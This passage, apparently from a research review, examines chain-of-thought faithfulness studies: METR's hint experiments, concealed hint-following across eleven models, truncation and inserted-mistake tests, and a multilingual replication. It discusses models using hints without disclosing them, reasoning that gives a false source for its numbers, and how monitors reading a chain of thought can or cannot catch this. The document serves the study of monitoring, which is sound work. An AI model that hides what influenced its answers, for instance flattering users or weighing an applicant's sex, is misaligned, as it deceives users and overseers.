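The figure of three cases depends on the relaxed definition of faithfulness, which requires the chain of thought either to acknowledge the hint or to show every major step in working it out. What METR calls strict faithfulness requires the chain of thought to acknowledge that the model is using the hint, much as the mention test does.

METR illustrates the difference between strict and relaxed faithfulness with the hint "answer is 7 + 8 * 2". In one invented chain of thought, the model fails to solve the original problem, describes a dream in which it had to multiply 8 by 2, gets 16, later adds 7, and answers 23. This chain of thought is unfaithful in the strict sense because it attributes the numbers to a dream, but faithful in the relaxed sense because it includes the whole calculation. A chain of thought that attributes the number 23 to divine inspiration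 is unfaithful in both senses.

The conclusion depends on how faithfulness is defined. The models were not reliably faithful by the strict standard, even on complex hints, but o3 rated more than 97% of the chains of thought as faithful by the relaxed standard when the model's chance of decoding the hint without written reasoning was 70% or lower. The three cases in 21,272 failed the relaxed standard, so the null result shows that models almost always wrote out the calculation or mentioned the hint, but not that they truthfully explained where the numbers came from.

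The appropriate standard depends on why someone is reading the chain of thought. A monitor looking for misbehaviour may need only the calculation, since arithmetic unrelated to the problem is suspicious whatever explanation accompanies it. METR tested this with a second judge that was given the problem and the chain of thought but not the hint. On the runs used to develop the judge's instructions, it identified 99.7% of the cases where the model had used a hint and cleared 99.95% of those where it had not. The task was easier than real monitoring because the hints accompanied problems the model could not solve, while the comparison cases were problems it could.

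A reader who wants to know why the model gave its answer needs more than this. The dream story would mislead that reader about the most important fact, that somebody supplied the answer. Zaman and Srivastava object that the strict test assumes a model's internal computation can be expressed as a neat step-by-step narrative. Their objection is a good reason not to demand every detail, but a weaker defence of a chain of thought that gives a false source for the numbers it uses.

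### Many runs of the same hints

The three cases are 0.014% of the 21,272 runs. If the runs were independent, the exact 95% confidence interval for the true rate would be 0.003% to 0.041%, or at most about one run in 2,400. If all three cases were mislabelled, the rule of three (3 divided by the number of runs) would put the upper limit at 0.014%, or about one run in 7,000.

The runs are not independent, however, because METR used each hint many times. If a hint contains a shortcut that lets the model decode it silently while solving the math problem, the model will probably use that shortcut on many of its runs. If a hint has no shortcut, the model will almost never decode it silently. In the extreme case, each hint either always produces unfaithful reasoning or never does, and running it 200 times provides no more information than running it once.

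METR did not confirm unfaithful reasoning in more than 1% of runs for any hint that required a chain of thought. The 131 hints include some easy ones, but if, for illustration, 100 of them required a chain of thought, then zero out of 100 failed, and the upper limit for the share of similar hints that fail would be about 3%. This is roughly 200 times the 0.014% limit calculated by counting runs.

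The truth probably lies between these extremes. Survey statisticians handle the problem with the design effect, which *GYROval* (2026), a paper on measuring cultural values in language models, attributes to Kish:

design effect = 1 + ρ(m − 1)

Here m is the average number of runs per hint, and ρ is the correlation between runs that share a hint. Dividing the number of runs by the design effect gives the number of independent runs that would be about as informative. The table applies this to 21,272 runs spread evenly over 100 hints, or about 213 each, and assumes none was unfaithful.

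| Correlation between runs of the same hint (ρ) | Equivalent independent runs | Upper limit for the rate of unfaithful reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 21,272 | 0.014% |
| 0.01 | about 6,800 | 0.04% |
| 0.1 | about 960 | 0.3% |
| 1 | 100 | 3% |

Even a correlation of 0.01 triples the limit. The formula describes the uncertainty of an average and is only approximate for events this rare, but it shows how strongly the limit depends on ρ. METR's data contain at most three unfaithful cases, too few for a useful estimate of ρ.

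Other evaluations show that such correlations can be large. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, examined a reading test with 9,622 questions about 588 passages. Allowing for questions that shared a passage made the standard error, a measure of the uncertainty of the average score, about three times as large. The test was therefore only about as precise as one with 1,000 independent questions. On another reading test, the increase was 10%. METR's own results suggest that ρ is above zero for hints. Measured faithfulness for easy hints was sensitive to small details of presentation, which was one reason METR wrote so many hints.

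The hints are related to one another. The 90 that METR built by combination use only five kinds of calculation, three of which it rates as hard. If none of these five kinds fails, up to about half of all kinds of calculation still might. The 41 handwritten hints add variety, but the number of independent kinds among them is unknown.

Counting runs is right for a claim about these 131 hints, used in the same way on similar problems. But monitoring in practice will involve situations that METR did not write, so the number of different hints matters more when deciding whether to rely on it. Running each of 1,000 new hints 20 times would narrow the wider limit much more than another 20,000 runs on the old hints.

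### How METR got the models to use the hints

METR analysed only hints that the models used reliably, and getting them to do so required the special prompt mentioned in the previous section. For Qwen3 235B, an open-weight model, METR accepted hints that the model used 60% to 70% of the time.

METR also excluded hints that a model decoded only sometimes, even with written reasoning, so the study provides little evidence about tasks at the edge of a model's ability. Those may be the tasks where a chain of thought is most likely to be confused or incomplete.

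The prompt matters more, because it makes solving the hint the model's task. It labels the mathematics question as an unsolvable problem and the hint as a solvable one, tells the model never to attempt unsolvable problems, and asks it to consult imaginary experts about the solvable one. The model is following instructions when it uses the hint, so it has no reason to keep the calculation out of its text.

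This makes the relaxed result less surprising. The study provides good evidence that a model told to solve 123 × 456 + 789 writes the calculation down if it cannot do it silently. But a prompt that asks for this behaviour provides little evidence about whether a model would do the same when using the hint went against its instructions.

The prompt could also make the models look less faithful under the strict standard. If the prompt presents the hint as an ordinary problem, a model may solve the problem without mentioning that it received help. Some failures under that standard could then come from the prompt rather than from a tendency to conceal. Neither definition gives a rate that transfers directly to hints that models find on their own.

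### Eleven models and sixty questions each

Emmons and colleagues gave Gemini models GPQA questions with no hint, with a simple hint that placed a wrong answer in the metadata, or with a complex hint that gave a rule the model had to compute to reach a wrong answer. They did not tell the models to use the hints. The models chose the hinted answer far more often with the simple hint than with no hint, and frequently did not mention the hint. With the complex hint, they chose the hinted answer only slightly more often than with no hint, and they often wrote out the computation when they followed the hint.

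Dhoot and colleagues repeated this on eleven models from six families, including Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and four Gemini models. For each model, they randomly chose 60 GPQA questions that it had answered correctly in at least two of four attempts. Their main measure is the share of questions on which the model followed the hint without disclosing it, minus the share on which it chose the hinted option when given no hint.

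For simple hints, this difference was positive in all eleven models, ranging from 3 percentage points for gpt-oss-120b and Nemotron3-120B to 38 for GPT-5.5. For hard hints, it was close to zero in most models. The clearest exception was Qwen3.5-122B at 17 points, but it received a different type of hard hint from the others. Qwen3-32B and GPT-5.5 were at 5 points. In general, only undisclosed following fell to the baseline. Claude Opus 4.8, for example, still followed hard hints often but nearly always showed the decoding.

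gpt-oss-120b, Nemotron3-120B and OLMo3-32B showed little or no difference between simple and hard hints. These models rarely followed even simple hints silently, so hard hints could hardly lower that rate further. Their low rates are compatible with the argument that hard hints force models to write out their reasoning, but they hardly test it.

The judge also applied different criteria to the two kinds of hint. It checked whether the chain of thought referred to or relied on the supplied answer for simple hints, and whether it performed the calculation for hard ones. This resembles moving from METR's strict standard to its relaxed one. A model that wrote "23 + 3 = 26, remainder 2, so (C)" without saying where the letters came from would count as disclosing a hard hint. Some of the fall in undisclosed hint-following may therefore come from the easier criterion. Scoring both kinds of hint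 by both criteria would measure how much of the fall this explains.

If a model never silently followed a hard hint on 60 questions, its true rate of doing so could still be as high as 5%. The published figures for hard hints combine three levels of difficulty, which gives up to 180 measurements per model. If these were independent, the upper limit would fall to 1.7%, but they come from the same 60 questions, so the real limit is between 1.7% and 5%.

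The baseline is also an estimate, so subtracting it adds uncertainty. The counts in this table are invented, but the differences match those the study reports. The intervals treat the two conditions as separate samples of 60.

| Chose the option with no hint | Followed the hint silently | Difference | 95% interval for the difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 of 60 | 3 of 60 | 0 points | −9 to +9 points |
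| 3 of 60 | 6 of 60 | +5 points | −5 to +16 points |
| 3 of 60 | 13 of 60 | +17 points | +4 to +29 points |

A result "near baseline" on 60 questions therefore rules out silent following as large as the 38 points that GPT-5.5 showed for simple hints, but not a rate of several percent, which would be hundreds of times higher than METR's three in 21,272. The 5 points for GPT-5.5 and Qwen3-32B could easily be noise, while the 17 points for Qwen3.5-122B probably are not. Because both conditions use the same questions, analyzing the answers in pairs might narrow these intervals somewhat.

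The usual interval formula, based on the normal distribution, would hide the problem because with no cases in 60 it gives a standard error of zero, as if the study had proved that the behaviour never occurs. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025) advises against the normal approximation for evaluations with fewer than a few hundred questions.

Few answers followed a hard hint, so the share of those answers that concealed the hint is even less certain. After correction for chance, Gemini 2.5 Flash had an estimated concealment rate of −35%, although a true rate cannot be negative.

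### Unable or unwilling

Dhoot and colleagues point out that a model that doesn't follow a hard hint may be unable to decode it, or may be less inclined to act on a hint once it has to reason about it explicitly. Their experiment cannot distinguish between these explanations. In an earlier post about the same work, Dhoot writes that the results are therefore not evidence about a model's inherent disposition to reason unfaithfully.

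In the tests of CoT necessity, nearly every model could decode nearly every hint when it had a chain of thought. A model that ignored such a hint on a GPQA question could therefore probably have worked it out in writing. METR also found that Claude 3.7 Sonnet ignored many hints by default but used them when the special prompt told it to. For that model, at least, much of the apparent resistance came from a tendency not to use the hints rather than an inability to use them.

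Silent following may be rare partly because a model that cannot decode a hint in one forward pass can follow it silently only by luck. But when Dhoot and colleagues compared five kinds of hard hint, undisclosed following never exceeded 30% for any combination of model and kind of hint, even where the model could decode the hint without a chain of thought. The models tended to write out the calculation anyway. Dhoot and colleagues suspect that training encourages this habit, but they did not test this explanation.

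How long this result will last depends on why models write out their calculations. If they cannot decode hard hints silently, a more capable model may succeed, as Opus 4.8 already does with the multiplications. If they can but write out the calculations from habit, later training could remove the habit without any gain in ability. Researchers could begin to separate the two explanations by running the same hints on the same questions with and without an instruction to use them, and by measuring how well models decode each hint silently. If a model decodes a hint silently when asked but writes out the working when it has a choice, it is writing from habit.

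### Hard questions and hard hints

These results seem to conflict with those of Chen and colleagues, who found that models mentioned the hint less often on harder questions. But METR and Emmons and colleagues made the hint itself harder to use, while Chen and colleagues made only the question harder, so their models could still use the hint without written reasoning.

A hard question may require the model to write out its work on the question, but it doesn't require the model to write about a hint such as a professor's opinion, which the model can take in at once however difficult the chemistry is. The model has to write about the hint only when the hint itself is hard to use. The table sorts the evidence by both kinds of difficulty, and a question counts as hard if the model couldn't answer it without help.

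| | Hint names the answer | Hint needs working out |
|---|---|---|
| Questions the model can answer | Dhoot and colleagues: silent following above baseline in all 11 models | Dhoot and colleagues: silent following near baseline in most models |
| Questions the model cannot answer | METR: chains of thought often unfaithful | METR: three plausibly unfaithful cases in 21,272 |

In both rows, silent or unfaithful use of the hint is rarer in the right-hand column. Chen and colleagues' comparison of MMLU with GPQA falls entirely within the left-hand column, so their result is compatible with the hard-hint results. The rows are not directly comparable, because METR used correct hints and a special prompt, while Dhoot and colleagues used wrong hints and no such prompt.

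Experiments that edit the chain of thought support the claim that answers to harder questions depend more on the written reasoning. In *From Decorative to Load-Bearing*, Jia and Mu (2026) took questions that Gemma-2-9B, a small open model, had answered correctly, changed one step in its reasoning, and had it continue from there. The changed step led to a wrong answer in 4% of cases on school arithmetic, 22% on MMLU and 41% on BIG-Bench Hard, and the model's unaided accuracy fell in the same order. The arithmetic problems received a different kind of edit, but the rise from MMLU to BIG-Bench Hard held for each of the five edits used on both. However, a harder question would not make the model write down an easy hint, since it can do all the necessary work on the question and still use the hint to choose between two options at the end.

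Question difficulty also changes how often models follow hints, which can distort a comparison between hints. When Dhoot and colleagues stopped limiting their test to questions that Gemini 2.5 Flash could answer, the model followed hard hints about twice as often and simple hints about as often as before. A study that pairs hard hints with hard questions could therefore count a guess as use of the hint when the model can't answer the question. A similar effect may explain part of the lower mention rate that Chen and colleagues found, since models are more likely to change their answers on their own when they find a question hard.

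In many cases that matter in practice, the question is hard but the hint is easy to use. METR's examples are a model that considers a protected characteristic when reviewing a job application and a model that tells users what they want to hear. A model may need pages of reasoning to review the application but none to notice the applicant's sex, so METR expects that the chain of thought may not reveal any influence it had.

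## Cutting the reasoning short on questions the model already answers correctly

When Lanham and colleagues edited chains of thought on easy science questions in 2023, the answer rarely changed. The model may have settled on its answer before writing anything, or it may have used its reasoning to reach an answer it could have reached without reasoning. If a model gets a question right with or without its reasoning, cutting the reasoning short can't distinguish between these explanations.

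### How the four edits work

Lanham and colleagues collected 100 chains of thought for each question, with an average length of four sentences. After each chain, they asked the model for the single most likely answer and recorded the probability it gave to each option.

In the truncation test, called early answering, the researchers cut the chain of thought after each sentence in turn, starting with no text, and asked the model for its answer each time. The matching rate is how often that answer was the same as the one given after the full text. It forms a curve when plotted against the share of the text that remains, and the curve ends at 100%. The score is the area over this curve, so a score of zero means that the answer never changed. Suppose that two-sentence chains of thought give matching rates of 40% with no text, 70% after the first sentence and 100% after both. With straight lines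 between the points, the average height of the curve is 70%, so the score is 0.30.

They used another model to write the inserted mistakes. They estimated that at least 80% of the rewritten sentences contained a plausible mistake, so up to 20% of the edits may have given the tested model no reason to change its answer. The score is again an area, this time based on where in the text the mistake appears.

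They judged the other two edits by accuracy. The rows of filler dots ranged from zero dots to the length of the longest chain of thought for the question. If a chain of thought helps only because a longer text gives the model more computation, dots should help too. They didn't raise accuracy on any of the eight sets of questions, and they lowered it slightly on some, perhaps because the model had not seen such rows in training. That unfamiliarity could also hide a benefit from the extra computation. He, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *Ceiling of a Task*, cite later work in which filler or pause tokens reproduced some of the gains from a chain of thought.

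Lanham and colleagues paraphrased only the opening of the reasoning because the last sentences nearly always state the answer, so a paraphrase of the whole text would have included it.

### What the authors concluded

The truncation scores ranged from 0.02 on ARC Easy, a set of school science questions, to 0.44 on AQuA, a set of algebra problems. The scores for inserted mistakes ranged from 0.07 to 0.52 on the same two sets. Lanham and colleagues interpreted a low score as a sign of post hoc reasoning.

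They allow that post hoc reasoning can be faithful and that reasoning that isn't post hoc can be unfaithful. They had no independent view of the model's internal process, so they could not check their interpretation or know whether they had considered every explanation. They also suggest that AQuA and the logic questions in LogiQA scored highest because the model had limited ability to answer them without a chain of thought.

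Later papers often omit these limits. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026), for example, concludes from the unchanged answers that "the written steps were not the ones that the answer depended on". The experiment doesn't support so strong a claim, mainly because the model was already so accurate.

### How many answers can change

Suppose a model answers 95 of 100 questions correctly without a chain of thought and 96 with one. Its answer can differ only on questions it gets wrong at least once, because if it is right both times, it has given the same answer. It makes five errors without the chain of thought and four with it, so at most nine answers can change. All nine would change only if the chain of thought corrected all five original errors and introduced four new ones.

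In general, if accuracy is a without the chain of thought and b with it, the share of answers that change lies between these limits:

|a − b| ≤ share that changes ≤ (1 − a) + (1 − b)

The upper limit can't exceed 100%. The share will usually be well below that limit, because a model tends to fail the same questions with and without the chain of thought. If three of the errors in the example are the same in both cases, the chain of thought corrects two answers and makes one correct answer wrong, so only three answers change.

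The table applies the upper limit to the results of Lanham and colleagues.

| Questions | Accuracy without CoT | Accuracy with CoT | Most answers that could change | Truncation score | Inserted-mistake score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AQuA | 28% | 43% | 100% | 0.44 | 0.52 |
| LogiQA | 42% | 43% | 100% | 0.26 | 0.31 |
| TruthfulQA | 59% | 63% | 78% | 0.11 | 0.20 |
| HellaSwag | 71% | 66% | 63% | 0.12 | 0.23 |
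| MMLU | 68% | 71% | 61% | 0.12 | 0.21 |
| OpenBookQA | 82% | 84% | 34% | 0.07 | 0.15 |
| ARC Challenge | 88% | 90% | 22% | 0.05 | 0.11 |
| ARC Easy | 96% | 96% | 8% | 0.02 | 0.07 |

If the model is at least as accurate with part of its reasoning as with none, the truncation score for ARC Easy could not have been higher than about 0.08, however much the model used its reasoning. The measured score was 0.02, a quarter of that limit. For MMLU, the score was 0.12, about a fifth of the limit of 0.61. Relative to these limits, the model's answers were no more fixed on ARC Easy than on MMLU, although the raw score for ARC Easy is a sixth of the score for MMLU. This comparison is crude, partly because 0.02 is rounded, but it suggests that accuracy accounts for much of the difference between the two sets. Accuracy doesn't explain everything, since AQuA and LogiQA have the same limit and quite different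 scores.

The limit also affects comparisons between models. On seven of the eight sets, a 13-billion-parameter model changed its answer after a chain of thought more often than the 175-billion-parameter model did. Lanham and colleagues concluded that larger, more capable models produce less faithful reasoning on most of these tasks. But a more accurate model has fewer wrong answers to correct, so the same trend could appear even if both models used their reasoning equally.

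### Being able to answer without the text

Truncation tests whether the model can answer without the removed text, not whether it used that text when it was available. Similarly, a shopkeeper who can add prices in her head may still use a calculator. If someone takes the calculator away and she gives the same total, that doesn't show that she ignored the calculator when she had it.

Two hypothetical models can both solve the library question without writing out any reasoning. When there is written reasoning, one always takes its answer from it and the other always ignores it.

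| What the model is given | Model that uses its text | Model that ignores its text |
|---|---|---|
| No chain of thought | (A) | (A) |
| Its own chain of thought | (A) | (A) |
| A chain of thought with a mistake that leads to (B) | (B) | (A) |

They differ only in the mistake. The limit in the previous table doesn't apply to this edit, because misleading text can make a model wrongly answer questions it would otherwise get right. On ARC Easy, every answer could in principle have changed.

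Inserted mistakes scored higher than truncation on all eight sets, and more than three times as high on ARC Easy. Some of the difference may be chance, since the model wrote new text after each mistake and could have reached a different answer anyway. Rewriting the same portion without a mistake would show how much. The score of 0.07 is still low, perhaps partly because the model repaired the errors or they didn't matter to the conclusion.

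Cox, Kianersi and Garriga-Alonso (2026), in *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought*, compared removing the chain of thought with replacing it with misleading text. They tested five small models on four yes-or-no tasks, using 50 chains of thought per model and task that had led to a correct answer. Replacing the chain of thought with an ellipsis changed at most 20% of the answers in 18 of the 20 combinations of model and task. Replacing it with a version that argued for the opposite answer had a much larger effect on some tasks. On Anachronisms, where the model must spot whether a historical statement mixes up periods, this changed more than half of the answers for every model, even though a chain of thought improved accuracy least on that task.

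Cox and colleagues treat removing the reasoning as the direct test of whether a model formed its answer beforehand, and conclude that for most combinations the answer did not depend on the text. That conclusion is too strong, because removal shows that the models did not need their reasoning, while the tests with misleading versions show that they often followed it when it was there. Text written to mislead may be more persuasive than a model's ordinary reasoning, so the second result may overstate how much models use their own text. Even so, it shows that the chain of thought can affect these models' answers to questions they can answer without it.

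### A replication on open models

Bentham, Stringham and Marasović (2024), in *Chain-of-Thought Unfaithfulness as Disguised Accuracy*, repeated the comparison of model sizes with three families of openly available models: Llama 2, FLAN-T5 (and the related FLAN-UL2) and Pythia DPO. Like Lanham and colleagues, they used the simplest form of the truncation test, asking each question with and without a chain of thought and treating the share of identical answers as a measure of unfaithfulness.

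A model can score high on this measure whether its answers are mostly right or mostly wrong. On ARC Easy, the smallest Pythia model never changed its answer, and the largest Llama 2 model kept its answer 92% of the time. Llama 2 was right on about 92% of the questions with or without a chain of thought. Pythia was right on 23%, which is no better than guessing, and apparently chose the same letter for every question. On TruthfulQA, where the correct option in the original data was always (A), the same Pythia model was right on 100% of the questions without a chain of thought and 98% with one.

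To correct for this preference for certain letters, Bentham and colleagues asked each question twice without a chain of thought, shuffling the options the second time. They then divided the original measure by the share of questions on which the model chose the same letter both times:

normalised unfaithfulness = (share with the same answer with and without a CoT) / (share with the same letter after shuffling)

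A model that knows the answer will choose a different letter when the correct answer moves to a different letter. When four options are shuffled randomly, the correct answer keeps its letter about a quarter of the time. The table applies the formula to three hypothetical models.

| Model | Same answer with and without CoT | Same letter after shuffling | Normalised score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always chooses (A) | 100% | 100% | 1 |
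| Guesses at random | 25% | 25% | 1 |
| Is always right | 100% | 25% | 4 |

After this correction, the small Pythia models no longer looked especially unfaithful, though larger Llama 2 models still scored as less faithful than smaller ones. Across all the models and sets of questions, the score now followed accuracy closely. Bentham and colleagues report that, in a linear fit, accuracy accounted for 74% of the variation in the score (R² = 0.74), up from 2.5% before the correction. They doubt that every model that does well on a task must be reasoning unfaithfully on it, and they advise against using the rate of changed answers to measure faithfulness.

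Some of this correlation follows from the formula. The always-right model in the table scores 4 whether or not it reads its own reasoning, and both models that know nothing score 1. The correlation therefore can't show that the measure reflects only accuracy. More accurate models might also rely less on their chains of thought, which would produce the same pattern.

The Llama 2 results show how much the measure depends on the questions. On ARC Easy, the largest model changed 8% of its answers, about half the 16% maximum possible given its accuracy. On AQuA, it changed 61% of its answers, and it was right on 26% of questions without a chain of thought and 35% with one. By the raw measure, the same model is 92% unfaithful on ARC Easy and 39% unfaithful on AQuA.

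### When the answer is settled early

When accuracy is already at its ceiling, the truncation result doesn't show whether models use their reasoning. But the ceiling isn't evidence that they do use it on easy questions. They may well be able to give the answer before they start reasoning, and write out the steps because of their training.

The best evidence for this comes from *Reasoning Theater* (Boppana, Ma and colleagues, 2026), which studied R1 and GPT-OSS-120B on a corrected version of MMLU and on the harder GPQA Diamond. The researchers tried to predict each model's final answer from partial chains of thought in three ways. The first used a probe, a small program trained to read the answer from the model's internal activity. The second made the model answer at once. The third used a monitor, a separate language model that read the text so far and reported which answer, if any, the reasoning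 had reached.

On MMLU, the probe and the forced answers were accurate from the start, while the monitor caught up later. On GPQA Diamond, all three began near chance and generally improved together. Boppana and colleagues measured the difference between how fast the probe and the monitor improved. For R1, it was 0.417 on MMLU and 0.012 on GPQA Diamond. The two benchmarks differed less for GPT-OSS-120B, at 0.435 on MMLU and 0.227 on GPQA Diamond.

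The probe was at least 90% confident from beginning to end in 215 of 522 MMLU responses from R1. One question asked what people had meant by "New World Order". R1 wrote that it needed to recall the term and went through all four options three times, but the probe's confidence did not change.

These results are harder to dismiss as a ceiling effect because they compare when the answer becomes available inside the model with when the text reveals it. They make a good case that much of the reasoning on easy questions comes after the model has a likely answer. But a person who is 90% sure of an answer may still check the alternatives before committing, and a monitor reading their notes would also identify the answer later than they did.

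An answer that can be predicted before the reasoning starts can also still change. Cox and colleagues trained probes to predict the final answer just before the chain of thought began. They scored each probe by how often it ranked a random "yes" case above a random "no" case, which would be 50% by guessing. On Anachronisms, the probes reached at least 98.8% for every model, yet misleading text changed more than half of the answers to the same questions. On logical deduction, where a chain of thought helped most, the probes reached only 69% to 88%.

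Cox and colleagues also altered the models' internal activity while they wrote, pushing it toward the opposite answer. This changed answers more often than pushes of the same size in unrelated directions. Some chains of thought then contained invented facts that supported the new answer, such as a claim that Lionel Messi plays basketball. In these cases, the early answer may have acted through the text, because the push affected every word the model wrote. Other chains of thought gave correct facts followed by an answer that didn't fit them, so the early answer clearly overrode the text.

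### Confidence during the chain of thought

A chain of thought can change a model's confidence without changing its answer, so *Analysing Chain of Thought Dynamics* (Lewis-Lim, Tan and colleagues, 2025) tracked the probability of the final answer after each step. The paper tested eight models on five sets of multiple-choice questions, mostly ones where earlier work had found that a chain of thought helped little. Three of the models were ordinary instruction-tuned chat models, two were reasoning models, and three were distilled models, which learn from text written by a stronger reasoning model.

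The distilled models changed their initial answer in 65% of cases on average, compared with 25% for the instruction-tuned models and 24% for the reasoning models. The distilled models also started out less certain and often corrected an initial mistake, while the instruction-tuned models often ended up about as accurate as they had started. Much of the difference may therefore come from the quality of the initial answers, since a model with poor first answers has more to correct.

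Measuring confidence can reveal changes that final answers alone would miss. In the distilled models, confidence often rose sharply near the end of the chain of thought, which suggests that they needed most of the text. In the instruction-tuned models, it stayed nearly flat on most tasks but moved more on GPQA, the hardest set. QwQ-32B, one of the reasoning models, showed clear shifts in confidence even when its answer stayed the same. However, confidence also has a ceiling, since a model that starts at 97% can hardly become more certain.

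Lewis-Lim and colleagues also added hints to the questions. In two of the distilled models, chains of thought that never acknowledged the hint still guided the model step by step toward the hinted answer. In the reasoning models, confidence in the hinted answer was high from the start, even when the text acknowledged the hint. Models thus sometimes relied on unfaithful text and sometimes produced faithful text without relying on it, so a flat line can't show whether the text is faithful.

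### Early answers on harder questions

Datta, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Decide Early and Explain Later*, made models answer after every sentence of their reasoning. Qwen3-4B, a small reasoning model, changed its answer on only 32% of questions, but that average combines very different tasks. Before brief fluctuations were smoothed out, its answer never changed on 98% of the tasks that required choosing a software tool, 59% of the multiple-choice questions and 19% of the mathematics problems, which had mostly numeric answers. Some of the gap between multiple-choice and mathematics comes from the format, because a model that guesses among four options will often repeat an answer by chance.

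Early settling also occurs on hard questions. On three much harder sets, including GPQA Diamond and problems from the AIME mathematics competition, Datta and colleagues found that 32% to 67% of the reasoning came after the last change of answer. *Concise-9B* (2026) reports 54% for Qwen3.5-9B on a hard set, and 59% where that model's final answer was wrong. A ceiling on accuracy can't explain these cases, because the model had plenty of room to improve.

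But researchers can identify the last change only in hindsight. If it were equally likely to fall anywhere in the text, half of the text would follow it on average. Some of that text may be a check that would have caught an error. *TERMINATOR* (2026), which trains a program to stop reasoning early, similarly notes that on harder problems the model may need the reasoning after an answer first appears to correct itself. To test whether such a check has any effect, researchers would have to give the model a wrong answer at that point and see whether the remaining reasoning changes it.

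### Questions that leave room for an effect

Removing the reasoning has a large effect when the model needs it. He et al. erased the chains of thought of open reasoning models with 1.5 to 32 billion parameters on the MATH-500 and AIME mathematics problems, and accuracy fell by 52 to 82 percentage points. They also prove that on tasks that need a long enough series of dependent steps, no transformer can keep its full accuracy if the content of its reasoning is replaced with something unrelated. This holds however the model was trained, even if the text is unfaithful or unreadable.

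In the same study, shuffling the sentences of a chain of thought did not reduce accuracy, but shuffling its tokens (the words and word fragments that a model processes) reduced it as much as erasing the whole text. The model clearly needed the text, but it could still find the answer with the sentences out of order. When He and colleagues kept only the beginning of the text, the remaining accuracy depended on how often that part already stated the answer. If an answer survives a late cut, the model may just have copied it from the part that was left.

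Truncation tests can be as uninformative on very hard questions as on very easy ones. *To Think or Not to Think* (2026) found that the length of the reasoning mattered mainly on questions that a model could solve some of the time. Accuracy stayed high on the easiest questions at nearly all lengths and stayed low on the hardest. A truncation test is therefore most informative on questions between these extremes. Anyone reporting one should give the accuracy without a chain of thought next to the share of answers that changed. With 200 questions like those in ARC Easy, at most 16 answers could change between no reasoning and full reasoning. With 200 like those in AQuA, at least 30 answers would have to change, because accuracy rises by 15 points.

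## The same questions in eight languages

Comparing easy and hard questions changes both the question and the model's need for written reasoning. Resck and colleagues kept the questions fixed and changed the language. Models are trained on far more English than Yoruba, so they should recall fewer facts in Yoruba. On factual questions, damaging the reasoning affected the answer much more often in Yoruba than in English. If the answer stays the same in English, that may be because the model could recall it.

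### Medicine and algebra in translation

The questions are in English, Spanish, Chinese, Japanese, Arabic, Bengali, Swahili and Yoruba. The English ones come from MMLU, and the others from a professional human translation of it. Developers don't disclose how much text in each language their models were trained on, so Resck and colleagues used the amount in CulturaX, a public collection of web text, as a stand-in. CulturaX has about 2.8 trillion tokens of English and about 43,000 of Yoruba.

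Four subjects, with 771 questions in total, mainly test knowledge: clinical knowledge, professional medicine, world religions and global facts. The other four, with 576 questions, mainly test reasoning: school mathematics, college mathematics, abstract algebra and formal logic. A feature of a language that affects both kinds of question equally, such as its script, can't produce a difference between them.

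The four models, Gemma 3, Qwen2.5, Llama 3.1 and Aya Expanse, are openly available and have 4 to 8 billion parameters. Each model wrote a chain of thought and an answer, and the researchers then applied versions of Lanham and colleagues' four edits to the chain of thought. To insert a mistake, they had a larger Qwen model replace one word with its opposite. Suppose a question asks what causes scurvy, and the options include (A) a lack of vitamin C and (B) an excess of vitamin C. The edit might change "a lack of vitamin C" in the chain of thought to "an excess of vitamin C". A model that knows the cause can still answer (A), while one that relies on its chain of thought will move toward (B).

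In the 2023 experiment, the model wrote new text after the mistake. In this one, the researchers kept the rest of the original chain of thought and measured how probable the original answer still was. The model therefore could not write a correction. But any later sentence that stated the answer also remained, which makes an unchanged answer more likely in every language.

### From 4% to 35%

On knowledge questions, the inserted mistake moved 4% of answers in English and 35% in Yoruba. An answer counts as moved if its probability falls by more than about 1% of its value, for example from 98% to 97%. This threshold is so low that many of the moved answers kept the same letter.

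Changes in the answer letter are rarer but show the same contrast. The counts below include only questions that the same model answered in both languages and where the mistake changed the answer in just one.

| Subjects | Changed in Yoruba only | Changed in English only | Ratio | Approximate 95% interval for the ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knowledge | 80 | 9 | 8.9 | 4.5 to 17 |
| Reasoning | 73 | 40 | 1.8 | 1.2 to 2.7 |

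The intervals assume that the answers are independent, which is not quite true because four models answered the same questions. Still, the intervals are far apart, and each of the four knowledge subjects had a higher ratio than any of the reasoning subjects. The trend was steepest for world religions, where accuracy fell from about 80% in English to 30% in Yoruba, while the share of answers that the mistake changed rose from 2% to about 10%.

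Resck and colleagues explain this by proposing that a model relies more on its reasoning when it has, or can access, less relevant knowledge, which they call the Reliance Hypothesis. Reliance should then be higher on knowledge questions in languages with less text, but about the same across languages on reasoning questions, because the model has to work out those answers in any language.

To test this, they fitted a line to reliance for each kind of question. For inserted mistakes, the slope per tenfold increase in text was −0.16 on knowledge questions and 0.01 on reasoning questions. They also tested the difference between the slopes directly, because finding one significant and the other not would not show that the two differ. The difference had the predicted sign in 11 of 12 combinations of edit and measure, and was significant in seven.

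They also conclude that models rely on their reasoning more often in languages with less text, but no more heavily when they do. The first claim has good support. The second rests on a slope that was not significant across eight languages, so it is a null result from a small sample.

### Recall and the English result

The Yoruba results show that these models don't always ignore their reasoning, since adding a mistake to it changed some of their answers. On the English knowledge questions, the same kind of edit left 96 of 100 answers unchanged. A researcher who had run only those questions would usually conclude that the models ignore their reasoning.

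The English result still shows that those answers depended little on the edited word. But it doesn't predict how the model will handle questions whose answers it can't recall, which are often the ones where a reader most needs the reasoning.

Boppana and colleagues provide independent evidence by varying the model instead of the language. They compared R1 with four smaller models distilled from it on MMLU questions. At the start of the reasoning, a probe could predict the final answer better for larger models. For the smallest model (1.5 billion parameters), the probe began near chance and improved sharply only in the second half of the reasoning. Larger models probably store more facts, though they also differ in other abilities.

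But written reasoning can also help a model recall facts. *Thinking to Recall* (2026) found that reasoning raised the chance that at least one of several attempts at a factual question was correct, for every model and set of questions it tested. *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (2026) argues that reasoning helps on such questions mainly by letting a model retrieve a fact it has stored but cannot produce directly. It distinguishes this from inference, in which a model might start from the fact that the band Oasis formed in Manchester and work toward a club there that hosted new bands. A Yoruba answer that depends on its chain of thought could come from either process. The Reliance Hypothesis covers both, because it refers to the knowledge a model can access as well as the knowledge it has.

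### Probabilities and changed letters

Resck and colleagues measured every edit in three ways. If p is the probability of the original answer before the edit and p′ its probability afterwards, the measures are:

- the change in probability, p − p′;
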